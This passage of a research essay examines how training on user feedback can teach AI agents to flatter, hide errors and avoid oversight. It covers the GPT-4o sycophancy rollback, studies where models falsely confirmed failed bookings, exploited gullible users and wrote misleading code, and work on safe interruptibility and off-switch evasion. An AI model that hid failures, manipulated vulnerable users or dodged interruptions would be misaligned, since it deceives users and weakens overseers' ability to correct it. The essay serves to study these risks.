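*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them to make their answers look better without improving them. A coding agent that learned to hide errors would do much the same, since its ratings would rise even though its code was no less faulty.

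Dissanayake and colleagues found that people miss many of the errors planted in an agent's code, but they didn't train a model on those people's reactions. Most of the evidence on whether such training would produce more of the errors that people miss comes from chatbots, simulated users and small models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and, late on Sunday, changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring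 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, from 2 May, explains that training combines several weighted reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

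An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply earns more when

$$0.4w > 0.2(1-w)$$

which means when w is above one third. At a weight of 30% training favours the frank reply, and at 40% it favours the flattering one. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

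The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

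Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the training had just started to reward. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on them whether or not its answers had improved. Cursor's A/B test has a similar weakness because it measures kept edits and dissatisfied replies, which are close to the user reactions that Composer's live training uses.

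Afterwards OpenAI made problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (stating false things as fact) possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned an early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not rule out further training on thumbs ratings in either account.

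The episode gives some support to Cursor's argument that real users expose bad behaviour, because OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of starting the rollout, partly from users' feedback. But flattery is visible in every reply and anyone can recognise it without checking a fact, whereas a wrong date on an invoice is much harder to notice.

### From flattery to hidden errors

The argument that coding agents face the same problem has four premises:

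1. Users give better feedback to work that looks good to them.
2. Work can look good without being good.
3. Training finds and strengthens whatever raises the feedback, including behaviour that only improves how the work looks.
4. An agent's users see only part of its work, so its appearance can differ a lot from its quality.

The argument from sycophancy is weaker for code than for conversation, partly because the feedback is different. A thumbs-up takes one click, and people may give one because a reply made them feel clever. A programmer who rewrites a line has at least read it, and flattery wouldn't have made the rewrite less work. The edit is also far more informative. A thumbs-down carries at most one bit, while a change to one line out of 200 also shows which line was at fault, which can add another 7.6 bits.

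But these advantages exist only for errors the user has found, because an edit contains no information about a mistake on a line that nobody read. Approving code also takes as little effort as giving a thumbs-up. Most of the testers in Anthropic's permission study approved a plainly dangerous command, even without flattery.

Code can also be run, and a program that won't start is plainly broken, however persuasively the agent describes it. In chat, a user who asks about a business plan may wait years to learn whether the advice was sound. This difference is probably the best reason to expect less trouble in programming than in chat. How much it helps depends on what people test, because a wrong program looks right if their tests miss the fault. The experiment by Wen and colleagues described below let people run the code, so it bears directly on this point.

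Training also doesn't find every gap. As in the simplified Tab example, the update is q(1 − q) times the gain in reward, where q is now the probability of the behaviour, so rare behaviours start slowly. If an agent hides an error in 0.1% of the cases where it could, and gains 0.5 by doing so, the update is 0.0005. If the same agent reads an extra file 30% of the time and gains 0.1 from it, the update is 0.021, about forty times as large. Early training would therefore mostly teach it to read more files. But if the probability of hiding errors ever rose to 10%, the update for that behaviour would be 0.045, about twice the update for reading the extra file.

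A programmer can check much more than the recipient of an ordinary chatbot answer can, including the changed lines, the terminal output and the project's history. But an agent produces far more of this material than most people will read, and Lang and colleagues showed mathematically that training on judgements from people who see only part of the evidence can favour hiding failures. Experiments are needed to test whether a real language model learns to do so.

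### A failed booking that the user cannot see

The closest experiment to a coding agent with a hidden error used a simulated ticket-booking assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the reactions of simulated users. The booking assistant, which had access to a booking tool, was one of their four settings.

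The tool failed in every conversation. In one, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* as an anniversary surprise for their parents. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, the user supplies them, and the assistant calls the tool, which reports that the database connection has failed. The user can't see the tool's output, so they can learn of the failure only from the assistant's next reply.

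Training repeated the following cycle until the users' ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model talks to users in freshly sampled situations, typically 160 per environment.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. For booking, this was also a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward is the average rating, weighted by how likely the simulated user was to give each number.
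3. The best sixteenth of the conversations, or 10 out of 160, count as thumbs-up. The worst sixteenth count as thumbs-down, and the rest drop out.
4. The model trains on those examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question.

This resembles the short release-and-retrain cycles of online reinforcement learning, with simulated people in place of customers.

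Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and during training the assistant stopped mentioning it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, for instance because of the weather, or kept asking for details as if the tool had never failed. The assistant learned to claim success because a false confirmation looks the same as a true one in the chat and so gets the same rating.

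Williams and colleagues also gave some models a private space to reason before replying. In a conversation about flights to Bali, the untrained model's reasoning included a plan to apologise and find a solution. After training, its reasoning included the sentence "Mentioning the error is not helpful." Models with this space typically didn't invent a booking, but they didn't mention the error either. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

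A false confirmation is a hidden error in the sense used here, though the training did not call for deception. The researchers rewarded user satisfaction, which led the agent to give false confirmations when the tool failed.

#### What happened when a judge filtered the data

An obvious remedy is to remove deceptive conversations before training. Williams and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto the harmful ones. In the booking setting, they showed it the tool calls and told it that the user couldn't see them and that hiding an error was a form of deception.

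The filter stopped the model from claiming bookings it had not made. Training then favoured steering the user away from booking altogether, which also avoided the error. The researchers consider this harder to detect, and point out that users would probably have discovered the false bookings eventually.

They also tried a judge that followed written principles, a judge that scored harm on a five-point scale, and a version that trained on vetoed conversations as bad examples. None was clearly best across the settings. The last corresponds to Cursor's fix for broken tool calls, which solved the problem by counting discarded cases as failures. The difference is that software can always recognise an invalid tool call, whereas a doubt about the weather in New York may be deceptive or sensible, and GPT-4o-mini often let it through. Problematic behaviour was still common in the booking conversations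 that passed the filter.

A coding agent could shift in the same way. If a filter removed every session in which the agent falsely reported that a test passed, the agent might learn to recommend leaving the test for later. The filter would then have no false statement to catch, and the user still wouldn't learn that the code was broken.

#### How far this carries over to code

The simulation made deception more attractive than it would normally be. The tool always failed, so no reply could lead to a ticket, and the error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking afterwards. A coding agent that hits an error can usually try to fix it. A working fix should please the user as much as a false report does, so deception has an advantage only when the honest attempt is likely to fail.

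However, the incentive would exist even if the tool didn't always fail. The assistant receives the error message, so it can treat failures differently from successes. If the tool worked nine times out of ten, the assistant could still learn to claim success when the tool failed, though it would have fewer failures to learn from.

The timing also favours the assistant, because the user rated the conversation before the day of the show. With a longer feedback window, the user would have complained about the missing tickets. The booking conversations lasted only two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten steps in some settings, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. They suspect that their training method was too weak for long conversations.

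Llama-3-8B is also small and old by now, and the users were language models that followed prompts. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to Llama, because harmful behaviour also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters. It is harder to say whether the effect depends on simulated users. Real people might forgive a server error that the simulated user punished, and then the assistant would lose less by being honest.

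### Exploiting two users in a hundred

In the booking setting, no user could see the failure. Williams and colleagues also tested a case where only some users were vulnerable. In a therapy chat, *gameable* users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit such as gambling or smoking, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model received notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

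Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to behave well with everyone else. An invented set of ratings shows why so small a minority is enough. Suppose good advice gets a 6 from everybody, while encouragement gets a 9 from gameable users and a 2 from the others. If q is the chance that the user is gameable, encouragement has an expected rating of

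$$9q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 7q$$

which is above 6 only when q exceeds 57%. A model that can't tell users apart should therefore give good advice when 2% are gameable. But if the notes make it 90% certain about one person, encouragement earns 8.3 with that person, and the rarity of such people no longer matters.

The model could also identify gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. When favourite colour was the only difference between the groups, it learned which colour to look for. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type from a short conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

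A coding agent's context contains many clues about how carefully its user checks, such as the user's test runs, the precision of their requests and any remarks about the code. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more hidden errors than beginners, so an agent could gain from telling the two groups apart. If an agent's hidden errors went from 5% to 50% of tasks for one user in fifty, the average would rise only to 5.9%, and most users would report no change. Williams and colleagues didn't test whether this happens with code, and users who rarely check may make too few complaints of any kind for an agent to learn much from them.

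This kind of targeting is also less likely when a company trains on feedback from paid evaluators, because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge it. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that live users are easier to exploit than paid evaluators. They oppose training on user feedback but expect companies to keep doing it for commercial reasons.

### Why sycophancy tests missed the change

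OpenAI's main technical lesson from April 2025 was to add tests for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues ran two such tests on models they had trained. Sharma and colleagues had published both tests in 2023. In the first, the model answers 1,070 quiz questions, sometimes after the user has suggested a right or wrong answer, and the score reflects how much the suggestion sways it. In the second, the model comments on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and a judge checks whether it becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work.

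The scores often didn't change, even when every simulated user in training was gameable. Models trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. A test for toxic language was no better at detecting the effects of training.

For the booking assistant this isn't surprising, because neither sycophancy test involves a tool that fails. Both measure whether a model agrees with an opinion the user has expressed, and the user in the booking conversation expressed no opinion on the database. An agent that hides failures could pass every test of agreeableness, so the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added wouldn't necessarily help with coding agents. A broader test might have found the bad habits, because they did spread across situations. A model trained only to give advice on risky habits also made false claims about bookings when the researchers tested it in that setting.

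Extra safety training made the tests even less useful. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, and these made up as much as 75% of the data in some runs. The harmful behaviour in the therapy chat hardly declined, but the models' benchmark scores improved.

A judge model could spot the blatant cases when it read conversations of the kind used in training, but it often missed the subtle steering in the booking setting. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

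### Programs that fooled their reviewers

Williams and colleagues had no human participants. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), and one of their tasks was programming. They compared each model before and after RLHF to find out whether the trained model's answers were more often correct or only more often convincing.

The programming experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-7B and APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem comes with about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program, could write their own test cases and run the code, and earned more for correct judgements.

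The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that the evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so the researchers imitated them by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two evaluators agreed with each other (0.63). True correctness, measured by the full set of 34 tests, correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

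In the second task, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of this model, one with a reward model based on careful, untimed judgements and the other with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

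| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, careful judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the figures allow a rough estimate of how many more wrong outputs people approved. Evaluators make two kinds of error, approving a wrong output and rejecting a right one. If the number of right outputs stays the same, approving one more wrong output adds one approval and one error, while approving one more right output adds one approval and removes one error. The change in approvals plus the change in errors is therefore twice the number of extra wrong outputs that people approved.

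For programming, that comes to (14.3 + 14.4)/2, so evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no more right ones. When the reward was based on Chatbot Arena votes, they approved about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and 1 more right one. When it was based on careful judgements, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones, so the training had made it harder for people to recognise both good and bad work.

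Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly laid out and the evaluator could find the error.

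The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code tested it instead, but training had taught the model to pass that kind of check. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This control makes it likely that the misleading programs came from the gap between the reward and what the researchers wanted, rather than from RLHF in general.

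The experiment partly answers the objection that people can check code by running it. The evaluators could run the programs, had an incentive to find errors, and knew the problems were hard, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong programs. But they had only ten minutes with somebody else's puzzle. A programmer who uses faulty code in their own invoice system for weeks has many more chances to discover the fault, and Cursor's later checks on whether the code survives would pick up some of those discoveries.

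There are other reasons for caution. With only ten evaluators, the programming result just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the models had only seven billion parameters each. The programming reward also came from two easy tests rather than from the human evaluators, who judged the final programs. The experiment shows that training on those tests produced code that deceived people. A reward from real users who had run two easy tests might well have the same effect, but it would also include their other reactions.

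Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs by *probing*, which looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal calculations. Probes had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But they did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, which had come to write misleading programs without anyone intending it.

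### The unfixable bug

Jamie Twiss linked such failures to user acceptance in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He had noticed coding assistants producing fewer syntax errors and crashes, and more code that runs cleanly but does the wrong thing. He sometimes went back to older models because of this.

His test was a Python program that uses a column missing from its data table. He asked nine versions of ChatGPT to fix the program, ten times each. No change to the code can supply the missing data, so a useful reply would say that the column is missing or help the user discover it. The older versions tended to do one of those things or add a check for the column. The newer ones were more likely to fail silently. A silent "fix" might fill the gap with row numbers, which removes the error message but leaves later calculations using meaningless values.

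Twiss attributes the change to training on whether users accept the code, and says he has no inside knowledge. His explanation fits the incentive described earlier, where code that silently assumes Tokyo time earns more than code that stops with an error. But the test measured what the models did, and several kinds of training could have led to it:

| Explanation | What else it would predict |
|---|---|
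| Training on users' acceptance | Silent failures increase most where users rarely notice them, and in models trained on live reactions |
| Training on whether code runs or passes tests | The same failures appear in models that never learned from users, mostly where tests don't check the results |
| Closer obedience to requests | The model reports the missing column if the request invites it to say that no fix exists |
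| Greater skill at guessing | The model also finds the right column more often when it exists under another name |

The risk is best documented for training on whether code runs. Wen and colleagues produced convincing but wrong programs using a reward based entirely on automatic tests. Cursor's Composer 2.5 recovered deleted code from leftover files in simulated tasks, where the reward came from tests rather than users. Such a reward can go wrong when a bug can't be fixed. If making the error message disappear earns a 1 and explaining the problem earns a 0, training favours hiding the error, even if no user ever sees the code.

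The case for user acceptance also has a gap, because the clearest public accounts of training on acceptances concern Cursor's models, while Twiss's nine models came from OpenAI. OpenAI has described using thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, but in its accounts of the GPT-4o update it doesn't mention training on whether programmers kept the code. Both explanations could also be true, since a company may train a model first on tests and then on user acceptances.

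Ten attempts per model is enough to reveal a large difference but not a moderate one. Three silent failures from one version and six from another would be weak evidence of a difference, because two identical models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. More attempts would make moderate differences easier to detect, but the test would still rely on a single bug, and a version that handles missing columns badly might handle missing files well.

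Other programmers had a very different impression of the same period. On 4 January, Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released late in 2025, as an inflection point that had made much harder coding problems solvable. This contradicts Twiss's broader claim that the quality of the main models had levelled off in 2025 and recently begun to slip, but it doesn't contradict his test result. A model can solve many more problems than its predecessor and still respond worse to the few that have no solution, and a programmer would be less likely to notice these worse responses among so many successes.

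A company that trains on both tests and users could tell the two main explanations apart with a larger version of Twiss's test. It would train one copy of a model on automatic tests and another copy on users' reactions, then give both a few hundred bugs that no code can fix. If only the second copy got worse, acceptance would be the more likely cause.

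## Learning to avoid the interruption instead of the mistake

When the programmer in the invoice session pressed Esc, the agent was rewriting a setup file that all her other tests depended on. If training penalizes the agent for her Esc, a later version can avoid the penalty by not making such edits, by making them in a way that she doesn't interrupt, or by making her less willing or able to interrupt.

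| What the agent learns to avoid | What it does in later sessions | Unwanted rewrites | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | It leaves setup files alone unless the user asks for a change | Fewer | Fewer |
| The interruption | It rewrites the file in one quick command at the end of a turn, before anyone can react | As many | Fewer |
| The user's readiness or ability to interrupt | It assures her that it has double-checked everything and suggests automatic approval, or it starts the rewrite in a background process that Esc doesn't stop | As many or more | Fewer |

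The company wanted the agent to avoid the act, but all three changes earn the same improvement in reward. The agent doesn't need to know what Esc is. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a robot that gets more reward from longer trials and can learn to lock a door because trials last longer when the door is locked. In the same way, a coding agent whose background jobs happen to draw fewer penalties would start more of them.

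### The cost of announcing a risky step

Suppose an agent is about to delete a column from a customer database. It can announce the step and give the user a moment to object, or it can run the command without saying anything. Suppose also that users interrupt 30% of the time after an announcement and 5% of the time when the agent says nothing. With a penalty of 1 per interruption, the average penalty is 0.30 for announcing and 0.05 for staying silent. The agent therefore scores 0.25 higher per step by staying silent, although the deletion is equally risky.

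Now suppose that the deletion would do harm in 30 of every 100 cases, and that users who hear about it stop exactly those 30. Without announcements they stop 5, and 25 harmful deletions go through. The penalty is smaller in the worse case. Later complaints could make up the difference, but only if they are very reliable. If users discover a share h of those 25 deletions before the reward is final, and each discovery also costs 1, silence costs

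$$0.05 + 0.25h$$

which is less than 0.30 unless h is 1. Users would have to catch every remaining harmful deletion in time just to make the agent indifferent.

What the agent learns also depends on credit assignment, or which actions the trainer penalizes for an interruption. When a user interrupts after the agent announces that it will delete a column, the deletion never runs, so the log ends with the announcement. Penalizing only the last action before the interruption therefore discourages the announcement but not the choice to delete the column. Penalizing the whole session discourages both at first. But as announcements become rarer, the average penalty for a deletion falls from 0.30 towards 0.05, so training discourages risky deletions less.

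The −1 should ideally go only to the planned deletion, because training then makes deletions rarer and has no direct effect on announcements. This requires the trainer to know what the user objected to. A message such as "don't drop that column" makes that clear, but pressing Esc without a message doesn't, and Anthropic's clusters suggest that many interruptions have nothing to do with a mistake.

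### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied a simpler version of the problem, in which interruptions carry no penalty. Their first example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so that trip earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, going outside now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody wanted to discourage it from carrying boxes.

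*Safe interruptibility* is the property that interruptions don't teach an agent to seek or avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour:

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here h is everything that has happened so far, π is the agent's own policy, and π^INT is the policy it follows during an interruption, such as standing still. I(h) is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ_t is the chance that the agent complies at time t. An agent is safely interruptible if, while it learns under these interruptions, its own policy still approaches the best policy for a world where nobody will interrupt it again.

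Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, differ on this. Both estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of action a in situation s, and both move that estimate a little after each step towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken next, which may be one that the interruption forced.

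In Orseau and Armstrong's smallest example, the discount factor γ is 0.5. One route earns 1 per step and passes through a place where people may interrupt the agent, while the other earns 0.9 per step and avoids that place. Without interruptions, the routes are worth 2 and 1.8. At the place of interruption, the agent's best action is worth 2 and the forced one is worth 1. Q-learning always values entering that place at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not people interrupt. If they interrupt half the time, Sarsa's target is 2 without an interruption and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 with one, an average of 1.75. That is below 1.8, so Sarsa learns to take the route where nobody can interrupt it.

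Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe-Sarsa" fixes this with a small change to the target, drawing the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the one the interruption forced. They also show that even an idealized agent, one that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can have a version of safe interruptibility.

Their result depends on conditions that live coding tools mostly don't meet:

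- The designers have already written a correct reward function for the task.
- The agent can reach every situation from every other one, and it tries every action in every situation without end.
- Early in training, the agent sometimes carries on after someone presses the button, because constant interruption could stop it from exploring. In a coding tool, some presses of Esc would do nothing.
- The guarantee concerns what the agent learns eventually, not how it behaves along the way.

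The first condition also rules out a penalty for interruptions. If interruptions are penalized, avoiding them becomes part of the task, and Q-learning will optimize for it as it does for any other part of the reward. RLIF, which gives a robot a reward of −1 whenever a person takes over, relies on this effect.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can have this property, including methods that adjust a policy directly. Cursor Tab is trained with one of these methods, policy gradient.

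### The off-switch test

A year later, DeepMind researchers tested both families of methods in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid puzzles in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the off-switch puzzle, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. To get there, it must pass through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the 100-step episode. The agent can disable the freezing by stepping on a button elsewhere in the grid.

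According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the puzzle, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42, and the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An agent that skips the button freezes half the time and then earns −100, so it averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, 67 points less than an agent that presses it. Leike and colleagues scored safety by counting reward only in episodes without a freeze. By that measure, the direct route is 4 points better.

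A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, didn't. Rainbow's result depended on the software recording "up" as the action when the agent chose "left" and the interruption forced "up". If it had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that going left sometimes fails. In the database example, the same rule would record the stop as the user's action and leave the agent's estimates of announcing and deleting unchanged.

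*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found that the difference depends on whether the quantity a method maximizes includes the effect of interruptions. Leike and colleagues had linked it to whether a method has to learn on-policy, as Sarsa and A2C do, or can also learn from other behaviour, as Q-learning can. But Safe-Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, learns on-policy and still ignores interruptions. So Cursor's insistence on on-policy data isn't a problem in itself.

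Their own test resembles a company checking an agent before letting it act. The agent chooses between a simulated task and the real one. In each, it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward to earn 1 more point. Before the agent acts on the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the agent cheats there.

| Method | What it learned in all 100 runs | Usual reward |
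|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task and try to cheat in both; the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version | Choose the simulated task, where nobody intervenes, and cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy with the highest reward | Choose the real task, behave well in the simulation, then cheat | 3 |

Doing the real task honestly would have earned 2. Langlois and Everitt distinguish steering towards situations with less oversight, as Empirical Sarsa did, from adapting behaviour so that it doesn't trigger oversight, as evolution strategies did. The first corresponds fairly well to avoiding the user's ability to interrupt, and the second to avoiding the interruption. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their terrible scores, because the flaw in the reward is obvious when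 the supervisor keeps catching the agent.

A session-level update optimizes for total reward, after subtracting any reward lost to interruptions. By Langlois and Everitt's criterion, it appears to belong with evolution strategies, at the unsafe end of their table. But their agents were tiny and practised for ten million steps in a world with three situations. A language model will see any particular risky deletion far less often.

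### The Off-Switch Game

An agent could also accept interruptions because it can learn something useful from them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

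In the database example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the column deleted, which would be worth 10 to the user, and a 30% chance that deleting it would be a disaster, worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the user knows which case it is and decides sensibly, announcing is worth 7, because the user prevents the disasters. Announcing therefore raises the agent's expected value by 6 compared with acting at once, whereas under an interruption penalty it lowered it by 0.25.

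Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person decides rationally, and strictly better when the agent thinks the step could turn out well or badly. The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. When the agent is 99% sure that the user wants the deletion, announcing it and waiting is worth 9.9, and acting at once is worth 9.7. At 100% the gain is zero, and any chance that the user will stop a good step by mistake makes acting at once the better choice.

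For less reliable people, they derive a general formula, assuming that the agent's belief about the step's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Δ is the advantage of waiting. The average 𝔼[π̇ᴴ] measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the step's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that they overrule the agent's best guess. If people press the switch at random, the first term is zero and waiting only loses value. In the example, if a user stops 30% of deletions at random, announcing is worth 0.7, which is less than 1.

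Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Real programmers may be closer to that case than one would like, given the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's permission study. If users stop 13.6% of the bad deletions and none of the good ones, announcing a deletion is worth 1.8, compared with 1 for deleting without asking. If they also stop one in eight good deletions, announcing is worth 0.9, and the agent does better not to ask.

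The main objections concern what the game assumes:

- *The user knows better than the agent.* *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance picks the value of the step, the person learns it and the robot doesn't. For hidden errors that is often false. The programmer who approved the nine-hour edit didn't know anything about it that the agent had missed.
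- *Nothing else can inform the agent.* Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. A coding agent can read the whole codebase.
- *Uncertainty is free.* An agent that designers make less certain than it should be wastes value, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. In a coding tool this would show up as needless questions, which Composer has already produced for other reasons.

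The game also describes an agent that already aims at the user's good. Training with a fixed penalty per interruption doesn't produce that aim. It penalizes every stop, even one that prevents a disaster, whereas the agent in the game would prefer to be stopped in that case.

### Ignoring interruptions or learning from them

These results support different ways for a company to handle an Esc. One is to keep interruptions from raising or lowering the reward. Safe-Sarsa does this through the learning rule. *Enter the Matrix* does it by having an interrupted robot go on believing that it is acting and earning reward. An agent trained this way has no reason to hide a risky step, because being stopped doesn't reduce its reward.

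Deleting interrupted sessions from the training data doesn't make training neutral toward interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote. An agent that is likely to fail a task would then gain by annoying the user into pressing Esc, much as Composer gained by breaking its tool calls.

Neutrality also throws away information. In the database example, a neutral agent keeps announcing harmful deletions, and users keep stopping 30 in every 100. Langlois and Everitt found a similar problem in another of the DeepMind puzzles, where a bottle of whisky gives a small reward and then makes the agent's later moves partly random. None of the methods they tested produced an agent that both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky, because each method either ignored all changes to the agent's actions or took account of them all. Langlois and Everitt's solution for the whisky is to treat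 its effect as part of the world instead of as a change to the action, but the designer has to make that choice for each kind of event.

The case for learning from interruptions is strongest where people can see the agent avoiding them. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent in the off-switch puzzle on a supervisor's preferences between clips of its behaviour. After 50 queries, the agent's preferred route avoided the button that prevents interruption in all 100 trials, because the supervisor would never favour a clip of the agent escaping interruption. But users can't give this kind of feedback about a deletion they never hear about.

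Much of the disagreement is about whether the reward is already right. Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is, so an interruption gives no new information about the task and ignoring it loses nothing. Companies train on corrections because their automatic rewards miss things that users care about, so an interruption may be the only evidence of a mistake. The Off-Switch Game also assumes that interruptions can provide information the agent lacks. That seems more realistic for a coding agent, so ignoring every Esc for the sake of safety would lose a lot of useful information, though a flat penalty for each Esc is a poor way to collect it.

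### Tests on language-model agents

Recent tests measure whether agents stop when someone tells them to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recorded agent sessions and checked what the model did next. It ran 63,000 trials, using seven models, 50 sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each session. A signature check let the model confirm that a request came from its real operator.

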